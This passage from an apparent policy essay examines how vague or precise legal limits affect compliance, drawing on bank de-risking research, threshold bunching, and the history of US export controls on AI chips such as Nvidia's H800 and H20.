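The working paper also considers a regulator that asks for less than it wants because it expects firms to add a margin. In the paper's example, with a spread of 20 and a penalty of 500, a nominal requirement of 57 would produce 100 units of precaution. This works only if the regulator knows how uncertain the firms are. Calfee and Craswell also show that risk-averse firms, which dislike a gamble even at fair odds, have a stronger incentive to overcomply. A start-up that one penalty could bankrupt is probably more risk-averse than a company with billions in revenue.

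### Experiments with vague instructions

In a laboratory experiment, Baker, Harel and Kugler kept the expected sanction constant while making either its size or its probability uncertain. Both kinds of uncertainty increased deterrence, which agrees with the risk-averse version of the model. However, the uncertainty was about the punishment. A developer under SB 53 can look up the maximum fine but may still not know what conduct would lead to a fine.

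In *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017) asked people to edit a document. They varied whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether the instructions mentioned good faith, and whether participants knew that somebody would review their work. Combining these variations gave eight groups. Because participants could make many kinds of edit, the researchers could measure compliance with the instructions separately from the quality of the editing.

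The researchers expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to raise compliance but harm performance and trust, the usual worry about box-ticking. Their main finding was that detailed instructions improved performance compared with vague ones. They limit this finding to tasks like editing, where people need information and guidance.

Whether AI developers are in that position depends on the developer. The leading companies know more about testing their models than any regulator does, so they would learn little from a detailed instruction. It could be much more useful to a company that passes a compute threshold for the first time and has never tested for dangerous abilities. The experiment is a poor guide to the rest of the problem because its participants were individuals doing a short task, with no legal department, no product launch to delay and no chance of a large fine. But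 it suggests that vagueness can lower the quality of work even among people who are willing to do it well, an effect that the Calfee and Craswell model leaves out.

### Banks that dropped their customers

The best evidence on firms comes from banking. A correspondent bank holds deposits and handles international payments for another bank, often in a poorer country. It also provides letters of credit, which reassure an exporter that a foreign buyer will pay. Laws against money laundering and terrorist financing require correspondent banks to check whom they deal with, but it isn't always clear how much checking is enough, and the requirements differ between countries.

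In June 2014 US authorities fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion for violating sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. The bank had set aside $1.1 billion for litigation, and the previous record was the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in 2012. Other banks concluded that mistakes had become far more expensive. Many stopped handling payments for client banks, called respondent banks, that brought in too little money to justify the risk and the cost of checks. This practice is known as de-risking.

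Borchert, De Haas and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Relationships*, asked respondent banks why they had lost correspondent banking services. Of the 131 banks invited, 91 banks in 28 countries completed the survey. The most common reason, at 37 per cent, was that the business did not justify the cost of additional checks on customers. Another 32 per cent cited stricter enforcement of the laws on money laundering and terrorist financing. Only 3 per cent thought lower demand from their own customers was important.

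The researchers then studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. They compared firms in towns where at least one bank branch had lost a correspondent with similar firms in towns where none had yet. Their matched sample had 23,751 exporters in 706 towns and cities. Firms in the affected towns were 3.8 percentage points less likely to export in the year of the loss and 35.2 points less likely four years later. After two years, their export revenue was 53.2 per cent lower than the comparison firms'. The affected firms made up some of the difference by selling more at home, but after four years their workforces were 11.8 per cent smaller. One of the two statistical methods found small differences between the groups before the cuts, so the direction of these effects is more certain than their size. In a later version of the paper, Borchert and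 colleagues add that small and medium-sized firms were hit especially hard and that some firms closed.

Other figures look less dramatic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues*, the number of active correspondent relationships fell by about 20 per cent between 2012 and 2019, while the volume of payment messages did not fall. A few small countries can still lose a great deal of trade without much effect on the world total. Banks in smaller countries may have been sending payments through intermediaries, which makes payments harder to trace, although the laws were meant to make tracing easier.

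The exporters were mostly ordinary businesses, so cutting off their banks was a form of overcompliance. The table above shows how that can happen. If serving a customer were worth 200 to the invented firm, it would continue at a spread of 20, where the law costs it 151, and stop at a spread of 100, where the law costs it 278. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of vagueness. BNP Paribas had broken sanctions outright, and the main change in 2014 was the penalty. The most common reason in the survey was the cost of checks, which can be expensive even when it's clear which ones the law requires.

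For AI, the closest match to a correspondent bank is a company that rents out computing power. It has many customers, some of whom bring in little money, and it can't easily see what they do with the service. If it faced large penalties for serving the wrong ones, it would probably drop small customers in certain countries first. Chip exporters make similar decisions about buyers. A frontier developer's legal risk, by contrast, comes from its main product, and abandoning that would cost far more than any fine in the state laws. It is more likely to give up something less central, perhaps a research service for biologists or the release of a model for anyone to download.

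### The case for leaving a limit vague

Some economists defend legal uncertainty. *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) starts from a regulator that can't see how much an activity is worth to each firm. EU competition law, for example, generally exempts agreements such as exclusive dealing if the firms' market shares are below 30 per cent. Firms know their own shares, but they can't be sure how the European Commission will define the market or measure sales.

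If everybody could measure market shares perfectly and the penalty were high enough, every firm below a 30 per cent threshold would go ahead with an agreement for even a trivial gain, and every firm above it would hold back, whatever the gain. Suppose instead that a firm with 25 per cent has a one-in-five chance of a penalty of 500. It will drop any agreement worth less than 100 to it. A firm with 35 per cent that has a four-in-five chance of the same penalty will go ahead if the agreement is worth more than 400. The uncertainty stops some low-value agreements below the threshold and allows some high-value ones above it. Lang calls this a screen and shows that it raises welfare if the regulator has chosen the threshold well.

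Calfee and Craswell reach a more pessimistic conclusion because they assume that all firms have the same costs and benefits, which leaves no differences to screen for. Lang lets firms differ but assumes that, for a given market share, private benefit and harm are unrelated. This assumption is doubtful for frontier AI. If two models are trained with the same compute, the one worth more to its developer is probably more capable, and may therefore be more dangerous. A screen that lets through the developers with the most to gain could then let through the most dangerous models. And if the possible harm is far larger than any company's profit, society gains nothing from letting through the offenders with the most to gain.

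Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) argue in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* that firms with very different costs will all take the same level of precaution under a known standard, while uncertainty spreads them out, so that firms with cheaper precautions take more. The invented example shows this pattern. Suppose four firms pay 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 for each unit of precaution. Under a known limit, all four would take exactly 100 units. With a spread of 20, they take about 149, 143, 136 and 0. Among the first three, firms with lower costs take more, but all three exceed 100, and the fourth, which would have obeyed a clear rule, takes no precautions. In the article's published version, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci conclude that uncertainty worsens incentives for firms with middling costs and improves them for those at the extremes, so the overall effect depends on the mix of firms.

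They also describe "projection," in which people who don't know what "reasonable" means guess partly from their own situation. Someone who finds precaution cheap tends to assume that it is cheap for others and that the law requires a lot, while someone who finds it expensive assumes the law requires less. Projection is useful if the differences in cost are real, but less useful if a developer thinks safety testing is expensive because it has never built a team to do it. It should be weaker among frontier developers than among the general public, because California requires the large ones to publish their safety frameworks and each can read the others'.

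The most intuitive defence of vague laws is that they are harder to evade and lead cautious people to stay well within the limit. Feldman and Smith question this reasoning. They object to the idea that only bad people look for ways around the law, and they argue that people's response to specific wording depends on trust and on what motivates them. If ordinary, well-meaning people also talk themselves into convenient readings, a vague law gives them more room to do it.

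The numbers only partly support this defence. At spreads of 5, 20 and 100, the firm stays well clear of the limit. At a spread of 200, or at a spread of 20 with a penalty of 125, it stops trying to comply, and a regulator would have been better off with a clear limit and some firms sitting exactly on it. So vagueness keeps firms away from the limit when penalties are large compared with the cost of complying and firms have a fair idea of what the law expects. Neither condition clearly holds for the duties in the state AI laws, because the fines are small and nobody yet knows what the authorities will accept.

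### Would a test with many factors chill innovation?

Critics of vague AI law emphasise its effect on cautious firms. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath, argue that a law needs clear criteria for which models it covers, because a qualitative test with several parts "would create too much uncertainty and chill innovation". They treat this effect as obvious and give no evidence for it. The prediction is reasonable for some developers, but only if the penalty or the cost of being covered is large compared with the model's value.

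A company rich enough to train a frontier model can deal with doubt about coverage by acting as if the law covers it, publishing a framework and reporting its incidents. This is overcompliance, but it takes some staff time and doesn't require abandoning a model. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's worry makes much more sense for small companies, for which doing the same could be a serious burden. But lawmakers could keep SB 53's revenue test, which spares small companies the heaviest duties, while replacing the compute number with several factors. A safe harbour would also reduce uncertainty about coverage. Without such measures, a multi-factor test would leave many more companies unsure whether they are covered than an exact number would, and some would pay for advice only to learn that they probably aren't.

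How much an unclear threshold deters harmless activity also depends on what the law requires of covered developers. If they only have to publish documents, a wrong guess about coverage does little harm. If they can't release a model until a regulator approves it, a developer unsure of its status might well delay a harmless model, as banks dropped harmless customers.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn think that compute thresholds affect innovation too. They expect an exact number to push developers towards designs that need less compute, for reasons unrelated to safety. They also suggest that some developers might train a model only up to the threshold and release it with errors and biases that further training could have removed.

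## How chipmakers design products just below precise export limits

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn expect some developers to stop training at the threshold. Those developers would be reacting to a notch, a cutoff where a small increase brings a sudden jump in burden. Income taxes mostly avoid notches because a higher rate applies only to the income above a certain level. A compute threshold or a chip limit imposes its whole burden at once, so some firms that would have slightly exceeded it stop just short. Economists call the resulting cluster bunching.

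Bunching is easier to see in chips than in models because chip specifications are exact and mostly public. The United States has also revised its limits several times since October 2022, so there is a series of designs to compare with the limits they had to stay under.

### Who stops at a notch

The following numbers are invented. A developer would like to train a model of size x, and the law imposes duties costing $16 million on any model above a limit L. If the developer stops at the limit instead, it loses

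$400 million × (log10(x ÷ L))².

The logarithm is base 10, so a developer that wanted a model ten times larger than the limit loses $400 million by stopping at the limit. Because the logarithm is squared, a developer that wanted a model only slightly larger loses almost nothing.

| Preferred size, as a multiple of the limit | Loss from stopping at the limit | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $0.7 million | Stop |
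| 1.25 | $3.8 million | Stop |
| 1.5 | $12.4 million | Stop |
| 1.58 | $16 million | Either |
| 2 | $36 million | Go over |
| 10 | $400 million | Go over |

Every developer who wanted between 1 and about 1.6 times the limit stops there, which leaves a cluster at the limit and a gap just above it. The gap widens with the cost of coverage. If coverage cost $1 million, only developers wanting up to 1.12 times the limit would stop there, and if it cost $100 million, those wanting up to 3.2 times would.

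Firms also cluster below a threshold in French labour law, where many obligations begin at 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found far more with 49 employees than with 50. From the shape of the cluster and the gap above it, they estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They also estimated that, by keeping productive firms too small, the rules cost the country 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 0.9 per cent if wages could fall freely. The cluster is visible in a simple count of firms, but the size of the loss depends heavily on assumptions about wages.

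A French firm has one workforce, so staying at 49 employees holds back its whole business. A chipmaker, however, can sell the full chip in most of the world and a weaker version in the restricted market, and it can often make the weaker version cheaply by switching off parts of the same chip. Chipmakers also have a strong reason to design for the limit, because crossing it would cost them much more than in the invented example. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had about $17 billion in revenue from China in the year to January 2025.

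### The 2022 limits and the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule set two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. At a public briefing, Kendler (2022), who ran export administration at the Commerce Department, gave them in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* as 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 600 gigabytes per second for sending data to other chips. (A number stored in fewer bits is less exact but faster to process.) Kendler said the rule covered only the most advanced chips of the time. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI training, falls just above the first threshold and exactly at the second, with 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a data exchange rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Its successor, the H100, performs 989 trillion operations per second and exchanges data at 900 gigabytes per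 second.

In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers with chip-to-chip speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the same change to the H100 to create the H800. The export rule covered only chips that reached its thresholds for both chip-to-chip speed and processing performance, so lowering either one was enough, and Nvidia left processing performance almost unchanged.

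Chip-to-chip speed matters because large models don't fit on one chip, so the chips constantly exchange partial results during training. The best public evidence on how much the slower links hurt comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the run at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. To cope with the slower links, the engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, to manage communication, and had to write unusually low-level code. The links therefore used up some computing capacity and a lot of skilled work, but they did not stop DeepSeek from training one of the strongest openly available models of its time.

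DeepSeek published that report more than a year after the United States restricted the H800. Tightening a limit stops new sales, but chips bought lawfully before then keep working for years.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the two numbers in October 2023. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency explained that it had learned of chips that could provide "nearly comparable" AI training ability to the ones it had restricted. Commenters had also pointed out several ways to calculate the 2022 performance figure, and the agency agreed that its notes had not been good enough for everyone to reach the same answer.

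The new measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bits per number.

A multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication and one addition, which explains the 2. Specification sheets usually count these as two operations, so in practice TPP is the published speed times the number of bits. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says the exporter must calculate this for every number format the chip supports and use the highest result. The H100's 16-bit speed gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its 8-bit speed is twice as high, so the TPP is the same.

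Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure applies when many of the numbers are zero and the chip can skip half the arithmetic. The legal measure excludes this speedup, so a TPP calculated from the data sheet's figure would be twice the correct one.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's processing dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing), counting only dies made with modern, non-flat transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

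The table gives approximate values for Nvidia's chips, calculated from Nvidia's published specifications and, for the H20, from widely reported ones.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Chip-to-chip speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
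| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a regular licence if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Chip-to-chip speed is no longer a criterion, so the A800 and H800 exceed the limits. The density limit is just below the A100's density, and the earlier limits were also just below the A100's figures.

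BIS added density to stop buyers from matching a restricted chip's power by buying several smaller chips. According to CSET, officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600 for this reason, but that alone would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips. Density separates new, efficient chips from old ones. Makers also can't avoid the limits by splitting a processor into small pieces, because they must calculate TPP and density for everything on the same circuit board.

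To spare gaming chips, BIS exempts chips below 4,800 that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres. CSET expects officials and lawyers to judge this from features such as high-speed connectors and from the maker's press releases. BIS therefore responded to chips designed just below an exact limit partly with more numbers and partly with a non-numerical standard. The added numbers fit Kaplow's point that complex law discourages manipulation.

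### The H20

The 2023 rule has a second band below the licensing limit, covering data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Exporters must notify BIS before shipping these chips to China, and BIS has 25 days to object.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside even this band. Its 16-bit speed is 148 trillion operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, or 98.7 per cent of the 2,400 threshold. It has the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, so its performance density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2.

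The rule's density limits explain why Nvidia kept the H20's TPP just below 2,400. At a TPP of 2,400 or more, a chip avoids the restrictions only if its density is below 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon. A standard chip-printing machine can't make a single die larger than about 860 square millimetres. Just below 2,400, the density only has to be under 3.2, which requires about 750 square millimetres. A single full-size die can meet that limit if its designer disables most of its computing capacity, and the H20 is close to the fastest data-centre chip that anyone could make this way. The density limit also makes the design more expensive, because Nvidia had to use a full-size die for a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's speed.

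Nvidia may have avoided the notification band as well partly because, as CSET noted, nobody knew what standard BIS would apply to notified chips. A company planning products years ahead may well prefer a weaker chip that it knows it can sell.

In December 2023 Nvidia also released a gaming card for China, the RTX 4090 D. The standard RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300. The Chinese version has about 4,700, which is 98 per cent of the 4,800 limit for chips not meant for data centres. It is unlikely to be a coincidence that two products came within 2 per cent of two different limits.

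Neither TPP nor density measures memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed makes a large difference when people use a finished model, because the chip writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and has to load the model's parameters from memory again for each one. If a model has 70 billion parameters stored in one byte each, or 70 gigabytes, the H100's memory speed allows at most about 48 tokens per second for a single user, and the H20's allows at most about 57.

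Reading the user's prompt is limited by arithmetic speed instead. At roughly 140 billion operations per token, the H100 could read about 14,000 tokens a second at its peak 8-bit speed, and the H20 only about 2,100. Servers answer many users at once and reuse each load from memory for all of them, so additional users add arithmetic but no loading. By the same calculation, the H20 writes faster than the H100 until about 44 users share the chip. These are theoretical ceilings, but they show that a chip with a seventh of the TPP could be as good as the original for some uses. For training, which depends mostly on arithmetic, matching one H100 takes between six and seven H20s.

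### From chip limits to totals

Officials next targeted the H20's memory, but without revising the formula. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in AI chips. The controls covered memory sold separately, not memory already inside an H20. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 now needed a licence. Nvidia's next design for China, the RTX 6000D, used ordinary graphics memory. Reuters reported that its memory speed was 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below a new cut-off of 1,400.

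In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the total computing power most countries could import. The standard allocation was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A cap on the total makes redesigning chips much less useful, because weaker chips use up less of the cap but also provide less computing power. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and, as Morrison Foerster report, formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

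In January 2026 the US government eased its policy on chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

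The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 20,900, or 99.6 per cent of the limit. AMD had launched the chip more than a year before the limit was set, so this is not bunching. According to a law-firm summary on JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the two chips could go to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the government, and the rule implementing this came out in January. Officials chose the chips first and then set the limit to include them. The new limit is nearly nine times the H20's TPP.

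The January rule also makes it pointless to design chips only for China. For each product, an exporter must show that the total TPP it ships to China and Macau is no more than half the total it has shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its cap is zero. According to the rule's summary, the chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The list of required certifications doesn't repeat this condition, though the cap would exclude most of the same products. Applicants must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

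Companies also gain less by staying just below the limit than they did in 2023. At that time, a chip just under 2,400 could go to most Chinese buyers without a licence. A chip just under 21,000 now still needs a licence, though the application will be considered. A company would therefore give up less performance to stay below the limit.

The November 2026 rule on remote access sets its threshold of 12 million TPP for a whole data centre instead of a chip, so using weaker chips doesn't help a customer who wants a lot of computing. The threshold equals about 760 H100s or H200s, or about 5,070 H20s. DeepSeek's cluster for V3 would have been about 2.7 times that size. At peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would need five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26. The incentive to stay just below the limit has moved from the chip designer to the data-centre operator,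 who may now prefer to supply no more than 11.9 million TPP to customers from arms-embargoed countries.

### Failed limits or intended sales?

A common reading of this history is that Nvidia repeatedly defeated the limits. The other is that the limits worked, because the government wanted Chinese buyers to have weaker American chips instead of the best ones or none. A chip at 99 per cent of a limit fits both readings equally well.

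American officials have supported both restricting China's access to advanced chips and selling it less powerful ones. Kendler said in 2022 that the rule aimed to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, but had been kept narrow to disrupt trade as little as possible. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off and China could use it for AI, she would restrict its export the next day. Later that month she told Reuters that Nvidia could and should sell AI chips to China, except for the most powerful ones.

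A chip's actual capabilities are better evidence of whether an export limit worked than officials' statements. By this standard, the 2022 limit failed. It was meant to restrict training of advanced models, but the H800 kept the H100's full TPP. BIS itself said in 2023 that it was closing off "technical workarounds". CSET notes that the companies developed the chips legally.

The H20 is a harder case. It has 85 per cent less computing power than the H100, which is a large loss for anyone training a model. The 2023 limit was aimed at training and mostly achieved that aim, so I would not call the H20 a simple failure of the rule. But the limit did little to restrict running models, even though the rule mentions the "development and deployment" of AI models as a concern. Running models then became more important, partly because newer models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer.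 A memory-speed limit from the start would have addressed this weakness, which any chip engineer could have described.

By 2026 the view that the government intended these sales is correct almost by definition, because the government chose the chips itself. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in its announcement that selling the H200 to China under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The usual argument is that the sales fund American research and keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software. This is a defence of the later policy, though, and doesn't show what the government intended in 2022. If BIS had planned then to allow sales of a chip with the H100's TPP, it would have had no reason to restrict the H800.

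### Do model developers bunch too?

Nobody has shown that AI developers keep models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and there are reasons to expect less of this than among chipmakers. A developer usually trains one leading model for all its markets, so selling a smaller one only where the law applies would require paying for a second training run. Falling behind competitors would also hurt it far more than publishing a safety framework. At 10^26, the full state duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which are the least likely to shrink a model to avoid paperwork.

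Bunching seems more plausible at the European threshold of 10^25 operations, which has no revenue test and is within reach of smaller developers. A company that wanted to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations might well use a sixth less compute to avoid exceeding the threshold. It still couldn't be sure of avoiding the obligations that apply above the threshold, because the European Commission can designate models below it.

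The public data are too rough to show whether developers keep models at the limit. Epoch AI, which maintains a large database of AI models, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Most of its figures are outside estimates, because leading developers rarely publish their totals, and even a good estimate can be wrong by a factor of about three. Suppose there are 20 models for every tenfold increase in compute and developers behave as in the invented example. They would hold about four models at the limit, shrinking them by only a fifth on average. Threefold errors would then scatter those four among the 19 or so models between a third of the limit and three times the limit, hiding the cluster.

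Training a model with less compute than a threshold is also weak evidence that the developer aimed to stay under it. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the European threshold, by the usual approximation of six operations per active parameter per token of training data. But DeepSeek trained it before the European duties applied and with a limited supply of chips, which is a simpler explanation for the low figure. Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model, but did not say how far below it was.

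Regulators will have better figures, but only for models above the threshold, because developers notify the European authorities when they cross it. Any models bunched just below the threshold will be missing from the official records. Researchers could look for a gap just above the threshold, as in the French data, but with a few dozen models a gap could easily arise by chance. Cloud providers' records cover training runs on both sides of the threshold and would be a better source, if a regulator could get them.

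## How firms respond to export duties without a fixed limit

The TPP limit in the November 2026 remote-access rule binds an exporter only if it has "knowledge" of how its chips will be used. Much of US export law depends on what an exporter knows about its customer's plans, which is much harder to establish than a chip's TPP. Some of these knowledge-based duties also apply to chips below the performance limits, so a chip designed to stay just under a limit may still need a licence for certain buyers.

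### What counts as knowledge

The export regulations' definition of knowledge, as the law firm MassPoint quotes it, includes "awareness of a high probability" that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts". BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the official "Know Your Customer" guidance, explains which duties depend on knowledge. They include the "catch-all" controls, which restrict otherwise ordinary goods headed for weapons programmes, and a ban on going ahead with a transaction after learning that somebody has broken the export rules.

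The guidance tells firms to watch for "red flags", which in BIS training slides include a buyer who is reluctant to say what a product is for, has little business background, or turns down routine installation. If there are no red flags, an exporter can rely on what its customer says. If one appears, BIS expects the firm to investigate and warns it not to "self-blind" by cutting off information. Refusing to ask questions is therefore no defence, but it is unclear how many questions are enough. BIS (2004) proposed a safe harbour tied to the red flags, but the regulations contain no general one today.

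Two of the knowledge duties matter most for AI chips. One requires a licence for certain goods if the exporter knows that they are for military use, or for a military user, in China and several other countries. BIS names some of these users but warns that its lists are incomplete, so an unlisted customer may still be a military user. The other covers chips for a supercomputer in China, which the regulations define as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 3,000 H100s would reach either figure. Although the definition is exact, a company selling 500 chips has to judge whether the buyer will install them with enough other hardware to meet it.

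Officials usually prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence. In July 2025 the design-software company Cadence agreed to pay BIS $95 million, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. It had sold about $45 million of hardware, software and technology to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List, the agency's blacklist of foreign organisations. BIS pointed out that the two shared staff and that some of the equipment was on the university's campus. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had known of the link.

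### Letters to a single company

BIS can tell a company that a particular export needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to a forbidden use, even if the company knows of no such use. Lawyers call these notices "is informed" letters, after the wording of the regulations. BIS (2008) described such provisions in its rules on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological uses, and its rule on military uses has one too.

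A company that receives a letter knows exactly which product needs a licence. But it could not have read that requirement anywhere before the letter arrived, and it may already have spent years on the product. Its competitors may not be bound until they get their own letters.

In August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed licences to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China. Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million of sales in that quarter were at risk. The general limits followed six weeks later. In November 2024 BIS also sent a letter to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, telling it to stop supplying certain AI chips to Chinese customers. A general rule followed in about two months. In both cases the letter restricted sales while officials finished the rule.

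The H20 letter of April 9, 2025 differed because Nvidia had designed the chip to stay under a published limit and had been selling it for about a year. Nvidia disclosed that the licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed, chip-to-chip speed or a combination of the two. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. So officials used the vague end-use duty to restrict a chip that the exact limits allowed.

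Nvidia first estimated that unsold stock and purchase commitments would cost it up to $5.5 billion, then recorded a charge of $4.5 billion. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. AMD, which faced the same requirement for its MI308 chip, warned of charges of up to $800 million.

In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant the licences. The following month President Trump said that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and sales did not recover. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter that ended in October.

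Trade negotiations seem to explain much of this, and they affected other letters too. In late May 2025 BIS told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to export to China, and in early July it withdrew the requirement as part of a trade truce. A vague standard normally becomes clearer as officials decide cases and explain their reasons. These letters clarify the law much less, since BIS does not have to publish them and may drop them for reasons unrelated to the risk. The public learned the terms of the H20 letter mainly because Nvidia has to inform its investors.

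### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS first wrote in its press release that using these chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within days it changed the wording, and it now describes the guidance as alerting industry to "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models.

The legal argument is the same in both versions. Huawei is on the Entity List, and BIS believes the Ascend chips were probably designed or made with American software or equipment without the necessary licence. Anyone who knowingly buys, sells or uses such a chip may therefore be dealing in illegally produced goods. The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS said it did not intend to act against people who obtain a chip solely to test what it can do.

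The first wording was a flat prohibition, which went further than the law because a violation depends on knowledge. The second is more accurate, but it may not change much for a company that takes US law seriously. Once BIS has announced that a named chip was probably made illegally, a buyer who has read the announcement will find it hard to deny being aware of a high probability that it was, so the guidance works almost like a presumption of knowledge.

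China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped enforce the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. A company with business in both countries could therefore get into trouble for either buying Ascend chips or refusing them, even if BIS made its wording clearer.

### How the foundry presumption made the duty checkable

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. To comply with the export limits, it has to know whether a customer's chip exceeds them, and the customer may lie. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that contracts may prevent a foundry from analysing the design file, and that the file may not reveal the chip's performance. If another company does the packaging, the step that joins pieces of silicon into a finished product, the foundry may never see the final chip.

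From 2023, BIS expected foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a red flag, whatever the customer said about it. But chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit, and the red flag did not cover them. TSMC then turned out to have made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese company, that were really Huawei's Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes a letter in which John Moolenaar, chair of the House of Representatives' China committee, says Huawei obtained millions of Ascend dies this way.

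In January 2025 BIS replaced suspicion with a rebuttable presumption, a legal assumption that holds unless the firm proves otherwise. Foundries and packagers must now treat any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, as a restricted data-centre chip. The original rule gave them three ways out:

- The designer is on a list of 33 approved companies, such as Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm, or qualifies temporarily because it is based in Taiwan or certain allied countries and lets the foundry report on it to BIS.
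- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies attests to the same thing.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

BIS calculates the transistor count by multiplying the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre by the area of the die. At 100 million per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion and passes, while one of 400 counts as 40 billion and fails. The foundry knows both numbers because it runs the process and makes the die, so it does not have to judge whether the customer is honest. The count is a rough guide to performance, but it is much harder to misstate than performance itself.

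Under the red-flag guidance, a foundry with no particular suspicion could sell. The presumption now requires a licence if the foundry cannot establish the transistor count. This is over-inclusive because it catches large non-AI chips from unvetted designers. BIS expected the cost to be small because companies in the favoured countries provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue. The rules still rely on judgement, since a government committee decides which companies to approve, using factors such as their compliance records, and foundries must still ask whether a newer customer seems to be overpaying.

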